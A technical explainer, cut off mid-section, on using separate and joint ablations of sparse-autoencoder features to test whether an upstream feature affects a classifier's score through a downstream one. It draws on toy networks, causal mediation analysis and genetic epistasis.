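# Testing whether upstream and downstream features are necessary for a classifier's score by ablating them separately and together

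## Feature nodes, target scores and the three ablations

An ablation experiment removes part of a trained neural network and measures how the output changes. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Here, a researcher removes two internal features, one of which the network computes earlier than the other. The researcher removes the earlier feature alone, the later one alone, and then both together, and compares how far the score of one class falls each time to try to learn whether the features affect that score along one route through the network or along separate routes.

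### From an input to a score

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Each of its layers computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. The last layer outputs one number per class, the logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an image classifier to tell 70 families of aircraft apart. Shortly before its output, this network has 768 numbers at each of 49 positions in the picture. It averages each of the 768 numbers over the positions, and a final layer computes the logits from these averages.

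A language model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it outputs a logit for each. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in", for which the correct class is "Rome". An ablation experiment designed for images therefore needs little change to work on text.

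The target score is the number whose change the researcher measures, usually the logit of one class or the difference between two logits. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies how a language model picks the right verb form, and one of its scores is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". This equals the difference between the two logits because the probabilities share a normalising factor. The drop is the target score of the intact network minus the score after an ablation, so a positive drop means that the removed part was supporting the class.

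Sharma also recorded a margin, the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. This works well for a single ablation, but a fixed pair of classes is cleaner for comparing several, because the class with the highest competing logit may change from one ablation to the next.

### What a feature node is, and how to remove one

A feature node is whatever unit the researcher chooses to analyse at a stated layer. The simplest choice is a neuron, which is one of the numbers in the layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier that each respond to curves of one orientation, and another neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Removing that neuron disturbs several unrelated things at once, so a drop in the "car" logit would be hard to interpret.

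Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get cleaner units. An SAE is a second, much smaller network that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer. It rewrites the layer's activation vector *x* as a sum:

*x* = *f*₁(*x*)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*(*x*)

Each *v* is a learned direction, and its coefficient *f* measures how strongly that direction is present in this input. A direction together with its coefficient is a feature. The term *b* is a constant, and *ε* is the error, which is everything the SAE fails to capture. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their SAEs to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero on any one input. An SAE usually has far more features than the layer has numbers; Sharma's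 has 8,192 features for 768 numbers. The error can be substantial, and in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, it accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

To remove feature *i* and nothing else, the researcher subtracts its term from the sum:

*x*′ = *x* − *f*ᵢ(*x*)*v*ᵢ

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, subtracts the feature's contribution at every position of an image and then runs the later layers on what remains. The subtraction leaves the autoencoder's error unchanged. When Cunningham and colleagues subtracted a feature that is active on apostrophes from a language model's activations, the logit that fell most was for "s", the token after the apostrophe in "let's".

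Sharma's method instead encodes the activation with the SAE, sets the chosen coefficient to zero, rebuilds the activation from the remaining features and continues from there. This discards the reconstruction error *ε* along with the feature, so part of any drop in the score comes from imperfect rebuilding. Sharma therefore ran a baseline that encodes and rebuilds without removing anything. With two features at two layers, the joint ablation would discard two errors and each single ablation only one, which is a good reason to keep the errors in.

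SAE features also depend on the particular SAE. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats a graph of such features as a hypothesis about the network's computation, since the researcher's own training procedure produced the nodes. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds, paired their features by direction, and ablated each member of a pair separately. The two ablations changed the network's output similarly for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. Changes counted as similar if the difference between them was at most half the size of the original change. A finding about "the wheel feature" may thus hold for one SAE but not for another trained on the same layer.

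### Upstream, downstream and circuit

We can picture the network as a graph whose nodes are the units of analysis. An edge is a direct connection through which one node's value enters another's computation. If the network computes one node before another and the first could influence the second, the first is upstream and the second is downstream. Two features from the same layer's SAE are neither upstream nor downstream of each other.

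Image classifiers contain many candidate pairs of upstream and downstream features. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector that the network builds from wheel and window features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes two layer 3 features, one for the bottom of the image and one for objects, that combine into a layer 4 feature for background at the bottom.

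Researchers test whether an earlier node influences later ones, because its position alone does not establish this. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ablated SAE features in networks trained on gene activity in single cells and recorded which features in later layers changed. Such a change shows influence but does not establish an edge, because the effect may pass through other nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish ablating a node, which alters the value that every later component receives, from ablating an edge, which alters it for only one chosen component. The experiment with two features ablates nodes, so removing the upstream feature affects the target score by every available route at once.

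A circuit is a set of nodes and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular computation. This is a claim because drawing the graph does not show that the network computes its answer that way. Miller and colleagues hedge their definition similarly.

### Necessary for what?

A node is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if putting its intact value back into a damaged run restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which two components are necessary but only one is sufficient. A language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". The completion fails if either the head or the neuron is damaged,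 so both are necessary. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron is enough to produce "Prize", because its intact value already carries what the head contributed. Restoring only the head doesn't work, because "Peace" is still missing from the input.

These ablations test whether features are necessary for a particular score, on particular inputs, with a particular replacement value. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed 15 features from GPT-2, an early language model, on a task where the model must choose the right one of two names. The mean logit difference fell modestly, from 3.71 to 3.33, while accuracy fell only from 100 to 98.4 percent. The features therefore contributed to the logit difference even though the model barely needed them to answer correctly. The effect of an ablation also depended on the inputs. Removing a single name feature caused an average loss of 0.67 logits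 on prompts where its preferred name was the answer, and practically no loss on other prompts.

Ablation substitutes a replacement value for the original activation. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the activation's average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components, because nothing makes it their neutral state. Zero is less arbitrary for an SAE feature, whose coefficient is already zero on most inputs. Subtracting the feature's term is equivalent to setting that coefficient to zero.

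How important a node appears can depend on the value that replaces its activation. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined neurons that help a simple classifier tell AI-written text from human text. Setting them to their mean activations lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of six text generators, hardly more than ablating random neurons did, and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. Yet inserting values from donor texts flipped "human" predictions at 10 to 16 times the random rate, which the paper counts as evidence of partial necessity.

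### The four runs

Suppose an image classifier receives a photograph of a car. An SAE at an early layer has a feature that activates on wheels, and an SAE at a later layer has one that activates on whole cars. The target score is the logit for "car". The example and its numbers are invented.

1. **Intact run.** Feed in the photograph, change nothing, and record the car logit. Say it is 10.
2. **Upstream-only run.** Feed in the same photograph and subtract the wheel feature's term at the early layer. Let all later layers recompute, the car feature included. The logit is 7, so the drop is 3.
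3. **Downstream-only run.** Leave the early layer alone and subtract the car feature's term at the later layer. The logit is 4, a drop of 6.
4. **Joint run.** Subtract the wheel feature's term and run the network as far as the later layer. Compute the car feature's coefficient afresh from the altered activations, subtract its term, and run the rest. The logit is 3.5, a drop of 6.5.

The two single drops add up to 9, but the joint drop is 6.5. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops, here −2.5. The result is called subadditive if the interaction is negative and superadditive if it is positive. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) makes the same comparison for an attention head and a feed-forward block in a language model, and recomputes the network for the joint ablation as in step 4.

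That recomputation is easy to get wrong. Ablating the wheel feature probably weakens the car feature, so a researcher who subtracts the car feature's intact coefficient in the joint run removes part of its contribution twice. The joint drop then comes out too large, which can hide the shortfall that the experiment is meant to detect.

A real experiment repeats the four runs over many images and averages the drops. Every run must use the same images, class and replacement rule, or the drops are not comparable.

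### The inference usually drawn

The comparison is meant to show whether the wheel feature supports "car" through the car feature. If it does, removing the car feature already cuts the wheel feature off from the logit, so also removing the wheel feature should lower the logit only slightly more. The joint drop should then be smaller than the sum of the two separate drops. Researchers often reverse this inference and conclude from a subadditive result that the two features lie on one causal path.

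Geneticists draw the same inference from organisms with two mutations. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* states that mutations with 20-fold and 10-fold effects should have a 200-fold effect together if the genes work independently, and that a smaller combined effect indicates that the genes belong to a common pathway or complex. (Multiplying the effects is the same as adding them on a logarithmic scale.) *Cooperative interaction of BMP signalling and Foxn1 gene dosage* says only that a smaller combined effect often indicates this, because one mutation masks the other. Its own experiment in mice found a larger combined effect. One genetic change had no effect alone and the other reduced a measure of thymus function less than 10-fold, but together they reduced it more than 1,000-fold. The paper concluded that the two act mainly in parallel pathways.

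In neural networks, it is less settled what it means when the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the single effects. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed pairs of units from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For one pair in the same layer, the joint effect exceeded the sum. The paper attributed this to redundancy, because with both units removed, no other unit was left to represent the necessary features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found joint effects well below the sum and also called this redundancy.

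## What the three drops show when the wiring is known

We can test the claim that a subadditive result indicates a shared path on a network small enough to work through by hand. We choose how its two nodes are connected, so we already know whether they share a path when we calculate what the three ablations give.

Let Δ_U be the drop from ablating the upstream node alone, Δ_D the drop from ablating the downstream node alone, and Δ_UD the joint drop. The interaction is then Δ_UD − Δ_U − Δ_D, and the overlap is the interaction with its sign reversed:

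overlap = Δ_U + Δ_D − Δ_UD

The invented wheel and car features had drops of 3, 6 and 6.5, so their overlap is 2.5.

### Why a shared path makes the drops overlap

The target score is *y*(*u*, *d*), where *u* and *d* are the values of the upstream and downstream nodes. The rest of the network can still change in response to these values, so the effect of *u* on *y* includes any route from the upstream node that avoids the downstream node.

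The upstream node has the value *u*₁ in the intact run and *u*₀ once it is ablated. The downstream node has the value *d*₁ in the intact run and *d*₀ once it is ablated. It can also take a third value. If the researcher ablates only the upstream node, the network recomputes the downstream node from what remains and arrives at *d*′. For the car feature, *d*′ is its weakened activation when the wheel feature is missing. The four runs therefore measure:

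| Run | Target score |
|---|---|
| Intact | *y*(*u*₁, *d*₁) |
| Upstream-only | *y*(*u*₀, *d*′) |
| Downstream-only | *y*(*u*₁, *d*₀) |
| Joint | *y*(*u*₀, *d*₀) |

Subtract the downstream drop from the joint drop. Both contain the intact score, which cancels:

Δ_UD − Δ_D = *y*(*u*₁, *d*₀) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*₀)

The right-hand side is the effect of the upstream node while the downstream node is clamped to *d*₀. Now suppose that the upstream node affects the score only through the downstream node. With the downstream node clamped, changing *u* cannot change the score, so the right-hand side is zero and Δ_UD = Δ_D. Putting this into the definition of the overlap gives

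overlap = Δ_U + Δ_D − Δ_D = Δ_U

The whole upstream drop overlaps with the downstream drop. This holds for any function *y*, linear or not.

If there is also a bypass, the right-hand side can be nonzero, and the overlap is the part of the upstream drop that disappears when the downstream node is clamped. Dividing the overlap by Δ_U gives that part as a fraction of the upstream drop. For the wheel feature, the fraction is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

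The derivation requires the downstream node to have the same value *d*₀ in the downstream-only and joint runs, and the order of the nodes to be known. Swapping the labels "upstream" and "downstream" doesn't change the overlap, so we cannot infer the order from it. In a neural network, the researcher already knows the order from the layers.

### Three small networks

In each of these networks, ablation sets a node to zero.

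In a chain where the upstream node is *u* = 3, the downstream node is *d* = *u* + 2, and the score is *y* = *d*, the intact score is 5. Ablating the upstream node leaves *d* = 2, so the score falls by 3. Ablating the downstream node, alone or together with the upstream node, takes the score to 0, a drop of 5. The overlap is 3 + 5 − 5 = 3, which is all of Δ_U.

**Chain with bypass.** The nodes are the same, but the score is now *y* = *d* + *u*, which is 8 in the intact network. Without the upstream node, *d* is 2 and the score is 2, a drop of 6. Without the downstream node, the score is 3, a drop of 5. Without both nodes, the score is 0, a drop of 8. The overlap is again 3, but this is only half of Δ_U because the upstream node contributes 3 through the downstream node and 3 directly to the score.

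**Parallel.** Here *u* = 3 and *d* = 5, neither node depends on the other, and *y* = *d* + *u*. The drops are 3, 5 and 8, and the overlap is zero.

| Network | Δ_U | Δ_D | Δ_UD | Overlap | Overlap ÷ Δ_U | Additivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Chain with bypass | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Parallel | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain, weak upstream node | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |

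A wrongly computed joint run can make a perfect chain look like two parallel routes. Suppose the upstream ablation has already reduced the downstream node from 5 to 2, and the researcher then subtracts the node's intact value of 5. The node ends up at −3 instead of 0, and the score is also −3. The joint drop is then 8, which equals the sum of the single drops, as it would for parallel routes.

A perfect chain is probably rare in a transformer, the architecture of most language models. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Information from an earlier component can therefore always bypass any later one, and the experiment can at best show that little of the effect takes that route.

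Overlap can also be negative. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe a toy network in which a later component erases the contribution of an earlier one. If *u* = 3, *d* = −*u* and *y* = *u* + *d*, the intact score is 0. Ablating the upstream node changes nothing, because the downstream node then has nothing to cancel. Ablating the downstream node alone raises the score to 3, a drop of −3. Ablating both leaves the score at 0. The overlap is 0 − 3 − 0 = −3, a superadditive result, even though the upstream node acts through the downstream one. When the two nodes' contributions add, a shared path gives a subadditive result only if it raises the score. McGrath and colleagues found something close to erasure in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Some late layers lowered the score of the model's top prediction, and lowered it less after the researchers ablated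 an attention layer that promoted that prediction.

### Why the additivity ratio misleads

The joint drop divided by the sum of the single drops equals 1 when the effects add up, but it is a flawed summary because it also depends on how strong the two nodes are.

A perfect chain can have a weak upstream node, for example with *u* = 0.5, *d* = *u* + 4.5 and *y* = *d*. The drops are then 0.5, 5 and 5, and the ratio is 5/5.5, or 0.91. The upstream node affects the score only through the downstream node, but a reader who takes a ratio of 1 to mean "separate routes" would conclude that the two nodes are nearly independent. The chain with a bypass has a ratio of 0.73, so it looks more like a shared path than this chain does, even though half of its upstream effect goes around the downstream node.

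The algebra shows where this comes from. Let *s* be the overlap divided by Δ_U, and let *r* be Δ_U divided by Δ_D. Then

additivity ratio = 1 − *s* × *r* / (1 + *r*)

The ratio thus depends on both the shared fraction *s* and the relative strength *r*. When *r* is small, the ratio is close to 1 whatever *s* is. If the upstream node is a tenth as strong as the downstream node, the ratio is 1 with no shared path and 0.91 with a perfect chain. Measurement noise could easily hide that difference.

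In practice, an early feature is often one of many that support a later one. If a car feature responds to wheels, windows, headlights and the road, removing the wheel feature alone would barely lower the car logit. The ratio would be close to 1 for each of these early features, even if each affected the logit only through the car feature.

The size of the overlap is similarly hard to interpret when it is reported without Δ_U. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for 36 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2, on a task that requires choosing the right one of two names. In each pair, the later head depends on information about the repeated name's position that the earlier head helps supply. All 36 interactions were negative, as this dependency would predict, but they ranged from −0.004 to −0.503. An interaction of −0.004 could be nearly all of a tiny upstream effect or a negligible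 part of a large one.

Overlap divided by Δ_U is the better measure, but it becomes unstable when Δ_U is close to zero. Suppose one image gives an upstream drop of 4 and an overlap of 4, and another gives an upstream drop of 0.1 and an overlap of −0.4. The two fractions are 1 and −4, and their average of −1.5 is meaningless. Averaging across the images before dividing gives an overlap of 1.8 and an upstream drop of 2.05, so the fraction is 0.88. Reporting all three drops is safer still, because readers can compute either measure from them.

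### The same quantities in causal mediation analysis

Epidemiologists often face this problem when they want to know how much of the effect of an exposure, such as a drug or a gene variant, passes through an intermediate variable, which they call the mediator. In the ablation experiment, the upstream node is the exposure, the downstream node is the mediator, and the target score is the outcome.

The total effect of the exposure includes everything that changes because of it. McGrath and colleagues show that an ordinary ablation measures a total effect, because the rest of the network can change in response. Δ_U is therefore the total effect of the upstream node. (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their effects have the opposite sign to a drop.)

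The controlled direct effect is the effect of the exposure while the mediator is fixed at a chosen value. The difference Δ_UD − Δ_D measures this effect with the mediator fixed at its ablated value, *d*₀. The overlap is then the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. Dividing the overlap by the total effect gives what epidemiologists call the proportion eliminated, which is the fraction of the exposure's effect that would go away if we could fix the mediator at *d*₀ for everyone.

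That question differs slightly from how much of the effect passes through the mediator. Fixing the mediator can remove an exposure's effect because the exposure needs the mediator to be present, even if the exposure never changes it. A match needs oxygen to light a fire, so removing the oxygen eliminates the match's effect. But the oxygen mediates none of that effect, because the match didn't supply it.

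*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for clinical researchers, warns against examining mediation and interaction separately when one variable may be involved in both. It adds that traditional mediation methods, such as multiplying regression coefficients along a path, assume that the exposure and the mediator do not interact. That would be a strong assumption for a trained neural network.

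### Splitting the upstream drop into four parts

In 2014 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a way to keep mediation and interaction apart. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out his four components for a single mediator, and in the notation used here they are:

- **Controlled direct effect:** *y*(*u*₁, *d*₀) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*₀). This is the upstream node's effect while the downstream node is ablated.
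- **Reference interaction:** [*y*(*u*₁, *d*′) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*′)] − [*y*(*u*₁, *d*₀) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*₀)]. This is how much the upstream node's effect grows when the downstream node goes from its ablated value to the value it has without the upstream node's help.
- **Mediated interaction:** [*y*(*u*₁, *d*₁) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*₁)] − [*y*(*u*₁, *d*′) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*′)]. This is how much it grows again when the downstream node goes on to its intact value, a change that the upstream node itself causes.
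- **Pure indirect effect:** *y*(*u*₀, *d*₁) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*′). This is what the upstream node's influence on the downstream node is worth when the upstream node contributes nothing else.

If we add the four together, every term cancels except *y*(*u*₁, *d*₁) − *y*(*u*₀, *d*′), which is Δ_U. Since the overlap is Δ_U minus the controlled direct effect, it must be the sum of the other three components:

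overlap = reference interaction + mediated interaction + pure indirect effect

Only the last of these is mediation alone. The reference interaction involves no mediation, because the network computes the downstream value *d*′ without the upstream node. The mediated interaction requires both mediation and interaction. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) note that statisticians often treat this component as a nuisance, and use three hypothetical examples to argue that it can provide useful clinical information.

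A fourth small network shows how the components can mix. Let *u* = 1, *d* = *u* + 1 and *y* = *u* + *d* + *u* × *d*. The product term makes each node strengthen the other's effect. The intact score is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Ablating the upstream node leaves *d* = 1 and a score of 1, a drop of 4. Ablating the downstream node also leaves a score of 1, a drop of 4. Ablating both leaves a score of 0, a drop of 5. The overlap is 3, so the proportion eliminated is 0.75.

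Two further runs are needed to split the overlap. Setting *u* to 0 while holding *d* at its intact value of 2 gives a score of 2. Leaving *u* at 1 while holding *d* at 1 gives a score of 3. With these, all four components can be calculated:

| Network | Controlled direct effect | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | Pure indirect effect | Δ_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
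| Chain with bypass | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Parallel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bypass with product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In the network with the product, the four components are equal. Clamping the downstream node eliminates three quarters of the upstream effect, but only half of the upstream effect involves the upstream node changing the downstream one, and only a quarter is mediation without interaction. The three drops are not enough to calculate the last two shares, because they give only the controlled direct effect and the sum of the other three components. In the extreme case *y* = *u* × *d*, with *d* independent of *u*, the proportion eliminated is 1 even though the upstream node has no influence on the downstream node.

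The result also depends on the value at which the downstream node is fixed. In the network with the product, the upstream node's effect is 1 if *d* is fixed at 0, 2 if it is fixed at 1, and 3 if it is fixed at its intact value of 2. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect with all other nodes fixed at their intact values, so in this network it would be 3, while the controlled direct effect is 1. In the chain with a bypass, both are 3 because the nodes' values are not multiplied together. Researchers comparing a "direct effect" from one paper with Δ_UD − Δ_D from another should check which value the downstream node had in each.

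Epidemiologists can rarely calculate these components for an individual, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the exposure. They estimate averages instead, which requires strong assumptions about confounding. The components are much easier to calculate for a neural network because, as McGrath and colleagues put it, the researcher knows the causal model completely and can intervene on it as often as needed. Each of the six scores in the decomposition takes one run of the network, so researchers have little excuse for leaving the overlap unsplit when their claim is specifically about mediation.

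### When the interaction terms are small

If the score is the sum of a part that depends only on *u* and a part that depends only on *d*, both interaction components are zero and the overlap is exactly the pure indirect effect. This is why the overlap gave the right answer for the first three networks. The usual reading of the three drops is sound to the extent that the real network's score is additive in this way between the values that *u* and *d* take during the ablations.

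Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a limit on how far it can fail to do so. In their setting the exposure is a change of prompt, the mediator is one component of a transformer, and everything that carries the change around that component is its bypass. They prove that the mediated interaction equals

δ_Mᵀ *H̄* δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in what the bypass carries, and *H̄* is the target score's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the runs. The mediated interaction is small if either change is small or if the score responds almost linearly. The same formula should apply when the exposure is ablating an upstream node, if the later node adds its output to the running total.

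Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this on 129 transformers that the Tracr compiler had produced from human-written programs, so the computation in each was known. In 99 of them, the mediated interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. This result may not hold for other networks, because Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions, which keeps the effects of different components from mixing. The researchers warn that trained transformers probably don't share this property.

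Their measurements on trained models support the warning. They ranked attention heads by indirect effect, with and without the mediated interaction. The two rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.996) on a verb-agreement task whose paired prompts differ by one word. On the task of choosing between two names, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Removing a feature completely is often a large change too, so it would be unwise to assume that the interaction terms in a three-ablation experiment are negligible.

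### Double mutants

Geneticists who compare single and double mutants have a harder task in one way, because they usually don't know which gene acts first and hope to find out from the experiment.

Phenix (2017), in a doctoral thesis on such experiments, distinguishes two ways of interpreting them. One is to calculate an interaction, as with the three drops. The other is to look for equality, for instance whether the double mutant looks the same as one of the single mutants. Both methods work in the chain, where the overlap equals Δ_U and the joint drop equals Δ_D. Equality is the more demanding test, since many networks have a joint drop below the sum of the separate drops but few have one that matches Δ_D.

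Leon Avery and Steven Wasserman set out the logic of the equality test in 1992. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* explains that they considered two genes and a signal, each either on or off, and deduced rules for telling which gene is upstream and whether it activates or represses the other. Suppose gene X switches off gene Y, and gene Y produces a visible trait. The trait appears where it should not in an organism without X, and never appears in one without Y. If an organism lacking both genes also lacks the trait, it matches the organism lacking only Y, so Y must be downstream, because the absence of X no longer matters once Y is gone. Geneticists call this masking of one mutation by another epistasis.

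The genes *ced-1* and *ced-3* in the roundworm *C. elegans* show that the rule depends on the kind of pathway. A Macmillan textbook reproduces photographs, published by Ellis and Horvitz in 1986, of worms with mutations in these genes. Certain cells normally die as the worm develops, and other cells engulf them. Worms with a *ced-1* mutation cannot engulf the dead cells, which accumulate and are easy to see. Worms with mutations in both genes have no visible dead cells, because without *ced-3* the cells never die. So *ced-3* acts first, and *ced-1* acts later on the dead cells that *ced-3* helped to produce.

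Here the double mutant looks like the mutant of the upstream gene, whereas in the example of X and Y it looked like the mutant of the downstream gene. This is because removing a clean-up step has no visible effect if there is nothing to clean up. In a neural network, the corresponding result is a joint drop equal to Δ_U, which means the downstream node contributes nothing once the upstream node is gone. The joint drop can also equal both single drops. If the chain had *d* = *u* instead of *d* = *u* + 2, all three drops would be 3.

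The comparison extends to groups of genes. *Dynamics of Cell Shape Inheritance in Fission Yeast* reports crosses between three mutants of genes that affect how the cell packages its DNA and four mutants of genes that control the direction of growth. Two mutations from the same group disturbed the cells' shape about as often as one did, but two from different groups disturbed it significantly more. The paper concluded that at least two separable pathways control the shape. This inference is sensible, and it is stronger because the pattern repeats across several genes in each group, a check that a single pair of features can't provide.

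Geneticists have also found limits to this reasoning that carry over fairly directly to ablation. *From Classical Genetics to Quantitative Genetics to Systems Biology* points out that the interaction term of a statistical model covers genes that act in a hierarchy as well as genes that don't. A nonzero interaction therefore doesn't show that one gene acts through the other, for the same reason that the overlap doesn't isolate the pure indirect effect.

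Even a known hierarchy can produce surprising measurements. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes a cascade that researchers built in bacteria, in which a sugar signal acts through two repressor genes in sequence to control a gene for a fluorescent protein. Mutations in either or both repressors could reverse the direction of a mutation's effect, so that a change that raised the output in one strain lowered it in another. A different arrangement of the same parts also produced such reversals frequently, so no one could have identified the arrangement from the reversals alone.

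Another difficulty is that the outcome may be measured far from the parts that interact. In *Emergence and propagation of epistasis in metabolic networks*, Kryazhimskiy (2021) derived how an interaction between two mutations with small effects changes between the reactions they alter and the growth of the whole organism, and a weak interaction may be distorted along the way. He also concluded that interactions between pairs of genes should be common, and should generally depend on the organism's other genes and its environment. A target score at the end of a deep network is similarly far from the two nodes, and the inputs correspond to the environment, so an overlap measured on one set of images may not hold for another.

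## Other reasons for a joint effect below the sum

A shared path usually makes the joint drop smaller than the sum of the single drops, but a smaller joint drop does not prove that two nodes share a path. Two unconnected nodes can produce exactly the same scores as a chain. The joint drop can also fall below the sum because of the scale on which the researcher measures the score, or because the researcher ignores the signs of the effects.

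### Two nodes that the score needs together

Suppose nodes *a* and *b* both equal 1, neither depends on the other, and the score is their product, *y* = *a* × *b*. The intact score is 1, and ablating *a*, *b* or both reduces it to 0, so the three drops are 1, 1 and 1. A chain in which *u* = 1, *d* = *u* and *y* = *d* gives the same three drops, because its intact score is also 1 and ablating *u*, *d* or both reduces it to 0.

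The four runs give 1, 0, 0 and 0 in both networks, so we can't determine from the scores which network produced them. The equality test from genetics doesn't help either, because the joint drop equals both single drops in each case. The networks differ in what makes up the overlap, which is all pure indirect effect in the chain and all reference interaction in the product.

An image classifier could easily contain such a product. For example, a car detector might activate only if the network has found both wheels and windows, with the wheel feature at an early layer and the window feature at a later one. Removing either feature deactivates the detector, and removing both has no further effect. The result looks like a path from wheels through windows to "car", even if the wheel feature has no influence on the window feature. In that case, a researcher who records the window feature's activation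 while ablating only the wheel feature would see that it hadn't changed.

The interaction between two nodes can also depend on the state of the rest of the network. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses a function of three random bits that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Ablation replaces a bit with a random one. The expected squared error is 0 with all three bits intact and ½ once any of them is random. Ablating the first bit alone, the second alone, or both together therefore raises the error by ½, which is the pattern of a perfect chain. If the third bit is already random, none of these ablations changes the error, and the interaction disappears.

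### Two nodes that can replace each other

Now let the score be the larger of the two values, *y* = max(*a*, *b*), with *a* = *b* = 1 as before. Ablating either node alone leaves the other at 1, so the score doesn't change and both single drops are 0. Ablating both lowers the score to 0, so the joint drop is 1. The joint effect is superadditive, with an overlap of −1.

In genetics, the extreme form of this is synthetic lethality, which *Genetic interaction networks* defines as the case where an organism survives either of two mutations alone but dies if it has both.

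The product and the maximum behave like the logical operations AND and OR. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for both in trained networks. They define three kinds of gate by how a receiver node depends on the sender nodes that feed it:

- In an AND gate, the receiver has a significant effect on the output only if all its senders remain.
- In an OR gate, one remaining sender is enough.
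- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own share.

Chen and colleagues run two searches to sort a network's connections into these gates. The first starts from the intact run, swaps in activations from an altered input, and keeps the connections whose replacement changes the output. The second starts from the run on the altered input and restores activations from the intact run. Breaking one connection into an AND gate disables the gate, but restoring only one connection to a disabled AND gate doesn't re-enable it, so only the first search finds the whole gate. Only the second search finds a whole OR gate. Connections that both searches find are classified as ADDER.

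They then removed one or two connections into the same receiver in GPT-2, on the task of choosing the right one of two names. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Subtracting their figures for the remaining effect from the figure for the intact gate gives these drops:

| Gate | First connection removed | Second connection removed | Both removed | Sum of single drops |
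|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| OR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ADDER | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

This is close to what the definitions predict, but it is weaker evidence for the gates than it looks, because the two searches had already selected connections by how the output responds to removing or restoring them. The AND connections were therefore bound to look important when removed one at a time. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If one search keeps many more than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabelled as AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues kept the numbers about equal.

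The functions of the connected components are more informative, because the sorting didn't use them. Chen and colleagues compared their gates with an earlier published account of how GPT-2 does this task. AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function. If this holds more widely, a researcher who finds a subadditive result for two features with clearly different roles should consider an AND gate.

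Chen and colleagues also mention a gate outside the three kinds, exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. If both nodes are 1, the intact score is 0, and the drops from ablating the first node, the second node and both are −1, −1 and 0, which is superadditive. If only the first node is 1, the drops are 1, 0 and 1, which is additive. Averaging over many images would mix the two patterns.

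### Redundancy and synergy

Researchers use "redundancy" for both superadditive and subadditive results, as the ablation studies mentioned earlier show. If two nodes are redundant in the ordinary sense, meaning that either can replace the other, removing both gives a superadditive result.

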